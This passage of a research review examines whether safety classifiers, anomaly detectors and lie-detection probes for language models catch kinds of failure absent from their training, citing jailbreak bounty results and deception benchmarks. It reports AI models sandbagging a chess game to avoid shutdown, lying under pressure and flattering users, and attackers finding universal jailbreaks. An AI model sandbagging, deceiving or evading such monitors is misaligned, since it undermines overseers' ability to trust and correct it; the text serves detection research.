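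Wrongful refusals were much more common on questions close to the forbidden subject. The detectors flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. They also blocked an extra 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry conversations. The average refusal rate can therefore be low even when a small group of legitimate users is refused often.

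When the developers left out the generated examples of permitted subjects but kept a general pool of harmless text, the detectors caught far fewer attacks. The detectors probably became worse at separating harmless requests from harmful ones, so keeping wrongful refusals down required a threshold that let more attacks through. Harmless training examples can therefore improve recall as well as precision.

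Adding more attacks didn't always help. Training the prototype on new jailbreaks invented by a language model improved it. But the developers left such data out of the chemical weapons version, because many of the supposedly harmless examples came too close to forbidden subjects and made the labels unreliable. They recommend checking that each generated attack gets a harmful answer from an unprotected model. Varying the training examples in more ways did generally make the detectors more robust, which fits the 20-round study's findings on variety.

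### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes later versions. More testing had revealed weaknesses in a system that judged requests and answers separately, so the new detectors judge each answer together with the request. The last two versions save computation by sending only suspicious conversations to a detector that needs more of it, much as Google did with its Gemini probes. The final version uses a linear probe for the first check.

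Attackers again looked for universal jailbreaks, this time with eight questions. In the table, a serious attack is one that got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Attempts | Serious attacks found | Per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detectors for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
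| One detector for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two detectors in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a second detector | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The final version used much less compute, and its refusal rate was far below the 2025 system's 0.38 points, although the two were measured on different traffic. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on it, and the only serious attack took 30 hours to find. No attack got the model to answer all eight questions in the required detail.

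The trend in serious attacks is encouraging, but the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious attacks on average. If attacks occurred independently, that many attempts would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Attempts by the same person aren't independent, though, and Cunningham and colleagues also changed the bounties and some of the questions between tests. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme eventually found universal jailbreaks for the version with two detectors in sequence.

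It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from training on attacks. Between versions, the developers changed what the detectors could see, which language models they were built from and how they worked together. They didn't compare otherwise identical detectors trained with and without attack data.

### Retraining after one observed attack

Another approach is to accept that some attacks will succeed and retrain quickly when they do. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a detector could learn from one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies.

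They gave each example to a language model and asked it to apply the same strategy to other harmful requests, up to 1,000 times per strategy. They then trained a detector on these variants and on harmless requests from real users, and set the threshold so the detector refused as much as before. The detector screened requests to three language models.

Averaged over the three models, the success rate of new attacks using the same six strategies fell by a factor of more than 240. The researchers also altered each strategy in a way the detector had not seen, for instance by hiding the request in a different code. The success rate of these altered attacks fell by a factor of more than 15.

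When the detector trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, about 12% of attacks succeeded, counting familiar and altered strategies together. Training on all the generated variants reduced this to about 1.3%. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's email experiment, by contrast, expanding a few spam emails tenfold or more did worse than doubling them. One possible reason is that a jailbreak strategy works like a template, while spam emails have less in common with each other. The jailbreak variants keep the disguise and change the request, which is also how most of the test attacks differed from the originals.

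Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules to block the attacks. The rules worked well on familiar strategies but did much worse than the retrained detector on altered ones. Testing only on exact repeats would have understated the difference between the two methods.

Wrongful refusals rose only slightly. But the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection, so the detector may have learned to recognize requests from that collection. Wrongful refusals could be more common among users who ask different kinds of questions.

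The altered attacks were still versions of the six strategies in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how the detector would handle an entirely new strategy. Peng and colleagues add that attackers who know how the retraining works might design strategies to exploit it, and that rapid retraining is a poor safeguard where one successful attack could cause great harm.

The method also depends on someone noticing the first successful attack. The researchers assumed that a slower check could recognise a jailbreak after the model had answered. This assumption is reasonable when the answer contains harmful instructions, but less so when it is a convincing lie.

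## Can training on known failures make new ones harder to catch?

Training on known failures can make a detector much worse at catching failures of other kinds, especially when the known ones closely resemble ordinary cases. Average recall may rise at the same time, so the loss is easy to overlook.

To measure the loss, researchers need to compare the detector with one that has never seen a failure. A normal-only detector learns what ordinary cases look like and flags anything that departs from them, an approach known as anomaly detection. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection for Finding Fraud in the Futures Market* (2023) describes a derivatives exchange, TMX, that had a promising normal-only detector and a small set of confirmed frauds, and wanted to know whether also training on the frauds would help.

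### Deep SVDD and Deep SAD

TMX's detector resembled Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), which trains a neural network on ordinary cases in four steps:

1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each case into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the case from them.
2. Keep only the compressing half, φ. Run the training cases through it and fix their average output as the centre, c.
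3. Train φ further to bring its outputs closer to the centre, by minimising the average of ‖φ(x) − c‖² plus a small penalty on large weights.
4. Score each new case by its distance from the centre, and flag those beyond a threshold.

To place ordinary cases close together, the network has to base its output on the features they share, not on how they differ. A case that lacks those shared features should then land further from them.

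Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, extended this method to use labelled failures. Their version, Deep SAD, adds a penalty for each labelled failure:

η ÷ ‖φ(x) − c‖²

The penalty is large when a failure lies near the centre. With η = 1, the recommended value, a failure at distance 0.1 adds 100 to the total and one at distance 2 adds only 0.25, so training pushes failures away from the centre. Without labelled failures, Deep SAD reduces to Deep SVDD, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the labels. Deep SAD is still in use. *Multimodal Learning for Arcing Detection in Pantograph-Catenary Systems* (2026), for example, draws on it to detect electrical arcing where trains take power from overhead lines.

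Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SAD on three collections of small images, each with ten classes. They treated one class as ordinary and the other nine as failures. They gave the detector labelled examples from one failure class and tested it on all nine, so eight were new to it. When labels were few, Deep SAD detected new kinds of failure better than a standard classifier did, and it improved as the labelled failures became more varied. The researchers concluded that developers should always use labelled cases if they have any. But they reported average AUC over all nine kinds, which could hide a large loss on one of them.

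### Gains on similar failures, losses on others

Ye and colleagues looked at each kind separately. They tested two detectors trained only on normal cases: Deep SVDD and an autoencoder that flags cases it reconstructs badly. They compared these with four detectors that also trained on failures: Deep SAD, a closely related hypersphere classifier, and two autoencoders trained to reconstruct failures badly. Each detector's threshold allowed 5% false positives.

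One of their three datasets contained radio measurements from a mobile phone network, some of which showed misuse of the spectrum. All the detectors trained on 20,000 ordinary measurements, and some also trained on 2,000 examples of one kind of misuse. The table shows recall for Deep SVDD, which trained without examples of misuse, and for two versions of Deep SAD, each trained on a different kind of misuse.

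| Misuse in the test | Ordinary data only | Narrowband (10 ms) added | Wideband (unblocked) added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowband, 10 ms | 3% | **99%** | 6% |
| Narrowband, 5 ms | 2% | 93% | 3% |
| Wideband, blocked | 99% | 38% | 100% |
| Wideband, unblocked | 99% | 50% | **100%** |

Bold marks the kind of misuse used in training. Narrowband misuse looked much like ordinary use, and Deep SVDD missed nearly all of it. Training on one kind of narrowband misuse fixed this for both narrowband kinds, but recall on the wideband kinds fell by 61 and 49 percentage points. The other three detectors trained on narrowband misuse also had recall 35 to 56 points lower on wideband misuse than the versions trained only on ordinary use.

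Wideband misuse looked very different from ordinary use. Training on it did no harm, but it hardly helped with narrowband misuse either.

The second dataset, Fashion-MNIST, contains small pictures of clothes. The ordinary cases were 6,000 pictures of tops, and the labelled failures were shirts, sneakers or an equal mix of the two.

| Clothing in the test | Tops only | Shirts added | Sneakers added | Both added |
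|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts | 9% | **71%** | 11% | **69%** |
| Pullovers | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coats | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dresses | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bags | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boots | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandals | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneakers | 55% | 12% | **100%** | **100%** |

Training on shirts, which look like tops, raised recall on pullovers and coats to around 90% but cut recall on boots from 92% to 29%. Average recall over the eight kinds that the detector hadn't trained on rose slightly, from 38% to 40%, so someone who looked only at that average would have missed the drop on boots.

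Adding sneakers restored most of the lost recall, which supports the advice to collect varied failures. But recall on trousers still fell from 32% to 5%, and it was only 6% when the mix was nine parts shirts and 10% when it was nine parts sneakers. Training on sneakers alone barely reduced Deep SAD's recall, though the hypersphere classifier's recall on trousers fell from 32% to 11%, with a lot of variation between runs.

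The third dataset, of satellite images, gave a similar result. When the ordinary cases were very damp grey soil and the known failures were damp grey soil, Deep SAD did much better than Deep SVDD on three kinds of land. But its recall was lower on soil with vegetation stubble (19%, compared with 40% for Deep SVDD) and on cotton crops (80%, compared with 96%). The autoencoders missed nearly everything in several classes of this dataset, with or without labelled failures, so they add little evidence.

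Ye and colleagues suggest that training on failures that resemble ordinary cases changes the scores more. To separate shirts from tops, the network has to rely on fine details, and it may stop using the features that made boots stand out.

The frauds a bank discovers most often are clumsy ones, and training on them is probably safe but may do little to help it catch well-hidden ones. The few well-hidden frauds it discovers could improve its detector much more, but training on them is also most likely to disturb the detector's scores for other kinds of fraud. These experiments used hundreds or thousands of labelled failures, so training on a dozen could have a smaller or less predictable effect.

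### Relative scoring bias

Ye and colleagues define the relative scoring bias as the difference in recall between two detectors at the same false positive rate:

relative scoring bias = recall of the new detector − recall of the baseline

The paper also proves how many test cases are needed to estimate this difference reliably. A positive difference is a gain. The detector trained on shirts had a difference of −63 percentage points on boots.

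If the scores follow bell curves, the bias is easy to calculate. Suppose ordinary cases and failures have equally spread scores, and a kind of failure scores d standard deviations above ordinary cases on average. A threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the ordinary average lets 5% of ordinary cases through as false positives, so

recall = Φ(d − 1.645)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Imagine that training moves a known kind of fraud from 1 to 4 standard deviations above ordinary payments, but moves a new kind from 2 to 1.

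| Kind of fraud | d before | d after | Recall before | Recall after | Relative scoring bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 4 | 26% | 99% | +73 points |
| New | 2 | 1 | 64% | 26% | −38 points |

If 90% of frauds are of the known kind, overall recall still rises from about 30% to 92%. In this example, training improves overall recall as long as the known kind makes up more than about a third of all fraud. But if fraudsters switch entirely to the new kind, recall drops to 26%, and the bank would have done better with its old detector.

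### Why a classifier can overlook the unfamiliar

A standard classifier has an additional weakness because it treats everything on one side of its boundary as ordinary, however far away. Deep SAD does this only for cases that land near the centre.

Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, use blood pressure to illustrate the problem. Suppose every known sick patient has high blood pressure, and a new patient has dangerously low blood pressure. A few healthy people have readings that low, but none of the known sick patients do. A classifier compares how common the reading is in each group, so it labels the new patient healthy.

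Suppose healthy readings follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and readings from known sick patients follow the same curve centred on 3. Only about one healthy person in 30,000 has a reading of −4 or lower, so a normal-only detector would easily flag a reading of −4. But that reading is about 15 million times as likely under the healthy curve as under the sick one, so the classifier gives the patient a probability of almost 1 of being healthy.

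Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024), in *Reimagining Anomalies*, showed a similar effect with coloured handwritten digits. Red digits and the digit one in any colour counted as ordinary. A classifier trained to separate these from blue failures had an AUC of 0.75 on failures of every colour. If it ranked the blue failures perfectly, its AUC on the other five colours would be only about 0.70. The researchers also trained a program to alter failures until the classifier classed them as ordinary. The results looked roughly like ordinary digits only when the original digit was blue, which suggests that the classifier had mainly learned to detect blue.

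A second classifier, trained on the same ordinary digits but with coloured letters in place of the blue failures, reached 0.98. The experiment therefore compares two sets of training failures rather than training with and without failures. Deep SVDD, which trains only on normal data, averaged 0.77 across seven versions of the coloured-digit task, so the blue failures may not have made the classifier any worse than a detector trained without failures.

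### Training on unrelated outliers

The coloured letters are an example of outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed as a way to detect unseen failures. Engineers collect a large, varied set of cases that are clearly not ordinary and train on them as well. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the general form of the loss:

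loss on ordinary cases + λ × loss on outliers

where λ sets how much the outliers count. For a two-class detector, the simplest version is to label all the outliers as failures.

This works very well on photographs. In *Reimagining Anomalies*, a classifier with outlier exposure had an average AUC of 0.96 on CIFAR-10, a collection of animal and vehicle photographs, compared with 0.55 for Deep SVDD. It may not need many outliers. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) found that a classifier with 256 random outlier images beat the best earlier methods on a benchmark built from ImageNet. A single well-chosen outlier gave an AUC of 0.79.

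Training on random photographs helped detectors much less with subtle failures, such as scratched or misshapen factory parts. Methods that gather ordinary cases around a centre did better than classifiers when there were fewer than 32 outliers to train on, or when the outliers were uninformative. Fraud and lies are probably subtle in the way those factory defects are. A detector could easily learn to separate transcripts from random web pages without learning anything about lying.

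Lau and colleagues instead generate outliers at random across the whole range of possible feature values and add them to the known failures. In the blood pressure example, suppose half the training failures are random readings between −10 and 10. A reading of −4 is then about 190 times as likely among the training failures as among healthy people, so the classifier flags it.

They tested this on medical records, network traffic, images and text, training on one kind of failure at a time. The random outliers improved a standard classifier on 19 of the 24 kinds of failure it hadn't trained on. Without them, the classifier did worse than guessing on two of these kinds, both network attacks. The table shows average precision, measured as the area under the precision-recall curve.

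| Unknown attack | Guessing | Classifier | Classifier + random outliers | Deep SAD | Deep SAD + random outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Probing | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Deep SAD did better without the random outliers than with them. Without them, it also did better than the classifier did with them. Its results on other data were mixed. This fits the explanation above, since Deep SAD already treats faraway cases as suspicious and has less to gain from the outliers.

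Random outliers also become less useful as the number of features grows, because they can't fill the space. Lau and colleagues prove a bound on the classifier's error. If the theorem's other constants take simple values, four times as much data halves the bound when there is one feature, but halving it with 100 features takes about 3,000 trillion times as much. Real data is usually easier than the worst case, but a probe may use thousands of activations as features. The bound also depends on the size of the smallest group, so generating more outliers can't make up for having only five known failures.

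### Keeping a normal-only detector alongside

A developer can also run both detectors and flag a case if either one does. In the bell-curve example, suppose the bank sets each detector's threshold to allow 2.5% false positives, so that the two together flag at most 5% of ordinary payments. They then catch at least 98% of the known kind of fraud and 52% of the new kind. The trained detector alone caught 99% and 26%.

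On the radio data, Deep SVDD and the Deep SAD detector trained on narrowband misuse would together have caught at least 93% of every kind of misuse, if a flag from either one counted. But each detector was allowed a 5% false positive rate, so the combined rate could have been as high as 10%. If one measurement in 1,000 were misuse, doubling the false positives would cut precision from about 2% to 1%.

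These are calculations. Lau and colleagues ran the most direct experiment, testing nine two-stage systems, and all nine performed about as well as guessing. In each system, a first detector picked out cases unlike anything in the training data, and a classifier then separated the remaining cases into ordinary ones and known failures. The first stage was not a separate normal-only detector with its own threshold, so the result doesn't rule out that simpler arrangement, but a developer would need to test it before relying on it.

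A detector trained only on normal data also misses failures that resemble that data. Deep SVDD caught only 2% to 3% of narrowband misuse, and a second detector would not have made up for this unless it had been trained on similar misuse.

### Methods designed for unseen kinds

Some researchers now design detectors for this situation, which they call open-set supervised anomaly detection. *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection* (2026) defines it as training a detector on many ordinary cases and a few labelled failures of some kinds, then using it to find failures of other kinds.

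Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026), in *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner*, checked how much progress such methods have made on networks of linked items, such as accounts or products. They ran two recent methods, NSReg and DEMO, and one of their own, OUTPOST, under identical conditions. Each method was trained on 50 failures of one kind. Five of the eight datasets contained several kinds of failure, made by relabelling small ordinary classes as failures, and the other three contained real fraud.

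A neural network changes throughout training, so its developer has to choose which version to keep. According to the audit, published results in this field typically use the version that scores best on the test set, which no developer could do in practice. Hossain and colleagues also chose versions by their scores on separate validation data, where every failure was of a known kind. This lowered OUTPOST's AUC by 0.045 to 0.080 on the three small relabelled datasets. On one of them, AUC for the unseen kinds alone fell by 0.178. So a developer who picks the final version by its performance on known failures may pass over one that is better at finding new ones.

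The choice of rule also changed which method ranked first on two of the seven datasets that all three methods could handle. With the realistic rule, the best AUC on the five datasets with unseen kinds, measured over known and unseen kinds together, ranged from 0.57, barely better than guessing, to 0.94. The audit didn't run a normal-only detector under the same conditions, so it doesn't show whether the labelled failures helped or hurt detection of the unseen kinds.

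Pseudo-labelling, in which a detector labels the unlabelled cases it is most confident about and trains on those labels, gave no benefit on real fraud. It raised OUTPOST's AUC by 0.038 to 0.065 on the small relabelled datasets, but removing it slightly improved the results on two of the three fraud datasets and made no clear difference on the third. Hossain and colleagues think this is because cases in a relabelled class are similar by construction, so confident guesses about them are mostly right. Real frauds need not resemble each other. But each fraud dataset has only one failure class, so none tests how the methods handle a new kind of fraud.

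*The Evolution of Video Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that detectors built on language models are gradually replacing open-set methods for video. The language models' earlier training may cover kinds of failure for which a developer has no examples.

### Why every method needs an assumption

Suppose a bank trains a fraud detector on past payments, none of which went to a certain new type of business. The first such payments might come from ordinary customers trying something new, or from victims of a new scam. The training data are the same in both cases, so the detector gives the payments the same scores and must be wrong in one of them. The bank can't use known frauds to tell which case it is in unless it assumes something about how new frauds relate to them.

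More data could settle this case but would leave other gaps. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves this more generally for detectors trained only on ordinary cases. Even if ordinary and new cases never overlap, no method can learn to separate them in every possible situation, because any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many situations. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) also proves that the task is impossible in some settings and gives conditions under which it becomes possible.

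One such condition in Garov and Chaudhuri's paper is that every failure lies more than τ away from every possible ordinary case. A detector can then accept cases within τ of an ordinary training case and flag everything else. It will never miss a failure, and its false positive rate approaches zero as the ordinary data grows. Another sufficient condition is that ordinary and new cases don't overlap and the density of either group changes smoothly.

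The methods in this section rely on less formal assumptions. A detector trained only on normal cases needs new failures to look unusual, and a classifier needs them to resemble the known ones. Outlier exposure works if new failures are more like the collected outliers than like ordinary cases. Deception makes all of these assumptions less likely to hold, because a fraudster can copy a customer's usual spending to make a payment resemble ordinary ones.

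Distance also depends on how the detector represents each case, and training changes that representation. In the radio data, nearly all the wideband signals lay beyond Deep SVDD's threshold. After Deep SAD trained on narrowband misuse, 62% of the blocked wideband signals fell on the ordinary side of its threshold, although the signals had not changed.

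## Do lie detectors for language models recognise new kinds of lie?

Lie detectors for language models usually do much worse on kinds of lie missing from their training data, and some score new lies as less deceptive than honest answers. Different kinds of lie seem to share some signal, but no detector has yet used it to catch new kinds reliably.

### Labelling a lie by comparing answers

Researchers can't look up what a language model believes, so they compare the answer it gives when asked a question neutrally with the one it gives under pressure.

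Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, turned this method into the test that supplied the dishonest answers for Tyagi and Heimersheim's probes. MASK has 1,500 examples, each about a fact that someone can check, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020. Each example goes through four steps:

1. Give the model a pressure prompt, a situation in which honesty conflicts with some other goal.
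2. Ask about the same fact neutrally three times. For yes-or-no facts, add two indirect questions about related details.
3. Have another language model reduce each response to a plain value, such as "yes", "no" or a number.
4. Compare the value given under pressure, S, with the value given neutrally, B. If S ≠ B, label the response a lie.

If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model has no clear belief and the example can't count as a lie. An evasive answer can't count as one either. Claims are compared with the model's belief rather than with the truth, which separates lying from being wrong. For example, the poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%, so a model that believed it was below 5% but claimed under pressure that it was above 5% would be lying, even though its claim was correct.

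*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in MASK, including requests for invented statistics, requests to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and challenges that tempt a model to repeat an earlier lie. All six concern explicit false statements, so MASK doesn't measure deception by omission.

Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic labels agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, with the pressure removed, whether its earlier answers had been true. Its replies matched the labels in 83.6% of cases, excluding evasive answers. Some mismatches may have occurred because the model stayed in the role the first prompt gave it, but a noticeable share of the labels is probably wrong.

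### Twelve ways to make a model lie

Hopkins and colleagues directly tested whether detectors recognise new kinds of lie, and published the results on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in August 2026. Many earlier detectors had learned from off-policy lies, which the models had not generated themselves and which might have taught the detectors the wrong features. To find out whether this explained the detectors' poor results, the researchers collected lies that models had generated themselves. They gathered about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings, and added some off-policy data for variety.

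Several settings came from MASK. Others tested sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability or underperforms on purpose. In one, a chess-playing model read in its prompt that its developers would shut it down if its rating rose too high, and then chose a poor move. Sycophancy settings tested whether a model would drop a correct answer to agree with the user. In another setting, the model learned that a star marked the right answer, then saw the star beside a wrong one. It often chose the starred answer and justified it with an argument about the subject, without mentioning the star.

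The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to read a transcript and say whether it contained a lie. They trained on half of the kinds of lie and tested on the other half, with equal numbers of lies and truths. AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds used in training, but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on the kinds left out, barely better than the same models did when simply asked without fine-tuning. Most of the gain came from the first 400 examples, and neither longer training nor a more varied mix of lies closed the gap.

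This gap is larger in practice than it looks. If the scores of lies and honest answers follow bell curves with equal spread, d standard deviations apart, then

AUC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

An AUC of 0.95 corresponds to d = 2.3, at which a detector with a 1% false positive rate would catch half of the lies. At an AUC of 0.70 to 0.75, it would catch only 6% to 8% of them.

Without fine-tuning, larger models often did better than smaller ones. Qwen3-235B had an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts, whereas Gemma-3-27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the kind of lie and the wording of the question. Models also did better when asked whether another AI had lied. Some test cases were easy, though. In a debate setting, the instructions told the model to lie, so a detector that could read them needed little else to identify the lie.

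### What transferred, and why so little did

Detectors transferred best between similar settings. Training on one form of sycophancy helped with other forms. Detectors also did better in the chess setting, where the model pretended to lack an ability, after training on cases where a model falsely denied that it could read ASCII art. But training on factual lies didn't help with role play, and detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never recognised sandbagging.

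Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that the model has no access to the cause of its own answer. In the star setting, it may therefore be inventing a plausible reason for its answer rather than concealing the real one. The better results for questions about another AI fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that a model playing a role may refuse to break character when asked about itself.

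Another possibility is that many of the labelled lies aren't lies. A model that is unsure of an answer may change it because the question was reworded, without intending to mislead. GPT-5 changed about a quarter of the labels when it reviewed them with full information about each case. In the setting that tested whether models favour their own earlier statements, it changed 46%.

The prompt may also change what the model believes. A model playing a company's press officer may hold a different view of why the company recalled a product. The detector would then learn to spot a change of context.

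All three explanations would let a detector do well on familiar settings by learning their surface form. The labels give some support to this. If a share e of the labels in each class were wrong at random, even a perfect lie detector would have an AUC of only 1 − e. GPT-5 agreed with a human labeller on 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the kind of lie, in a sample of only about ten cases per kind. With that many random errors, detectors could not reach an AUC of 0.95 on most kinds. Either the labels are better than the small sample suggests, or the errors follow patterns that the detectors learned along with the lies.

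The study covers fine-tuned Gemma-3 models, which are far weaker than current models. Tests on larger models were inconclusive because prompting alone worked so well that it left little room for improvement. None of the settings involved a model deceiving people as part of its own plan, which Smith and colleagues argue researchers cannot yet test for.

### One general probe or several specific ones

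If detectors learn particular kinds of lie, a developer could train a separate one for each. Natarajan and colleagues tested this with probes trained on pairs of instructions. The language model Gemma 2 9B received an instruction to be honest or deceptive, followed by a factual statement that was the same in both cases, and the probe learned to identify from the activations which instruction the model had received. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't learn whether the statement was true instead.

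Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUC, while the choice of factual statements accounted for 2.5%. The researchers therefore wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, hoaxes and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

A probe with generic instructions had an average AUC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate cases, reached 0.721, a gain of 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each dataset in hindsight gave 0.797, a gain of 0.108 over the generic probe.

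The larger gain is an upper limit, because the probe that scored best of the 16 on the test data may have done so partly by luck. Luck doesn't explain the whole gain, though, since the best probe on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice. The researchers also generated test cases for each kind of deception. The probe for that kind beat the generic one on 12 of the 16 kinds and was among the top three on eight, where chance would give about three.

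Even a well-chosen probe could perform poorly. On MASK's lies about well-known facts, the generic probe had an AUC of 0.374, worse than guessing, and the best specific probe reached only 0.697. The generic probe sometimes flagged honest answers from models whose role called for a lie, such as one playing a Boeing spokesperson.

A developer who doesn't know which kind of deception to expect could run all 16 probes, but if each one flags 1% of honest answers, together they could flag up to 16%. The real figure would probably be lower, since many probes gave similar scores to the same answers.

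### Lies that score lower than the truth

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released in 2025, contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models, in seven datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) summarises its results. Probes trained on instruction pairs did little better than guessing on most of the datasets, at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers. A language model that judged the transcripts did best overall.

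In the hardest dataset, a model must say whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. A false "I don't know" can match an honest one word for word, so the judge couldn't tell them apart. The benchmark's probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC of 0.12, so it gave the honest answer a higher deception score than the lie in 88% of pairs. Reversing the scores would give an AUC of 0.88, but a developer would need labelled lies of this kind to know to reverse them.

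Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found the same reversal in another model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They trained probes on direct lies, in which a model made something up. On false denials of hazardous knowledge, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.14 at one depth in the model and 0.13 at another. But a probe trained on half of these denials, using activations from a follow-up question, reached about 0.95 on the other half. The model's activations therefore did separate these lies from honest answers, but the first probe hadn't learned to detect that difference from direct lies.

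Moustafa and colleagues also compared training on fabrications, omissions or exaggerations alone, on a mixture of all three, and on none of them. The mixture was not the best choice on any of the four datasets. They suggest training several specialised probes and having a program send each case to the right one. New kinds of lie would still be a problem, because the program would have to recognise a kind it had never seen.

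### Is there a general signal of deception?

These failures don't rule out a general signal, because a probe trained on one kind of lie might miss it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found evidence that such a signal exists. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one kind of truth, such as facts about the world or events in fiction, worked well on other kinds but did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, with an AUC of about 0.55. A single probe trained on every kind did well on all of them, including sycophantic lies.

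The researchers then removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes on what remained. These probes could still detect the kind of falsehood they were trained on, but their accuracy on other kinds was close to chance. So the model's activations contain both general and specific signals, and a probe trained on one kind of falsehood may pick up any combination of them.

However, the successful general probe had trained on every kind it was tested on. Suppose there are k kinds of lie, and each shifts the activations by one unit in its own direction, u₁ to u_k, all at right angles to each other. A probe could use the sum of these directions as its weights:

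w = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k

Every known kind of lie then raises the score by 1, because w · u_i = 1, so the probe looks general even though the kinds have nothing in common. A new kind of lie whose direction is at right angles to the rest does not change the score. Ying and colleagues think their general directions may be sums of this sort. When they pushed a smaller model's activations along the specific directions, most made it favour correct answers slightly more, while the general direction had the opposite effect.

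The better test is to leave one kind of lie out of the training data. Hopkins and colleagues did this and found little transfer, but Al Zami and colleagues got a more encouraging result with probes on Llama-3.3-70B. They used six datasets, five from Liars' Bench and one of instruction pairs. Probes trained on one dataset had an average AUC of 0.732 on the other five, while probes trained on five together averaged 0.850 on the sixth.

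The two results may differ because the lies arose in different ways. In four of Al Zami and colleagues' six datasets, someone tells or encourages the model to lie, so a probe tested on one of these datasets had usually been trained on similar ones. This explanation would also fit the transfer that Hopkins and colleagues found between similar settings.

### A detector built from role play

Al Zami and colleagues also looked for a general signal without using any labelled lies. They asked each model to answer questions in deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor or a witness feigning amnesia, and in honest roles, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each group and took the difference:

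d = average over deceptive roles − average over honest roles

An answer gets a high score if its activations lie far along this "persona direction". The table compares this direction with probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others.

| Model | Average AUC, single-dataset probes | Average AUC, persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.75 | 0.92 |
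| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.56 | 0.45 |

The persona direction did better on three of the four models, and the researchers couldn't explain its failure on Qwen. Part of its advantage comes from a weak baseline. If the false denials of hazardous knowledge are left out, the Llama probes trained on several datasets together did almost as well as the persona direction, scoring 0.915 to its 0.917. A direction built from flattering and blunt roles, with no deceptive role, reached 0.936. These directions may therefore measure something broader than deception.

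On the false denials, the persona direction mostly tracked the wording of the replies. Flagging every reply that denied knowledge would give an AUC of 0.916 without reading any activations, and the persona direction scored 0.912. Among replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." (78 lies and 112 honest replies), its AUC fell to 0.721, within the range that random directions reached.

For these lies they built another detector, the knowledge direction. They wrote 60 questions that Llama could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and put the same denial after each one. Since the replies were identical, the difference in activations must have come from the questions. This direction had an AUC of 0.793 on the identical replies, above the random range. It also worked on Mistral and barely on Qwen, but not on Gemma, which had only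 34 lies to test. It may reflect what the model knows, or some other difference between the questions.

Recall was again low despite a high AUC. At a 1% false positive rate, the persona direction caught 47% of Llama's lies, and none of the six detectors compared at that rate did better on any model. In an outside competition, the persona direction averaged 0.705 across eight datasets, while an ordinary probe trained on instruction pairs averaged 0.784. The leading entries used more active methods, such as asking the suspect model to judge its own transcript, which is consistent with Hopkins and colleagues' good results from prompting.

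### Lies that come from training

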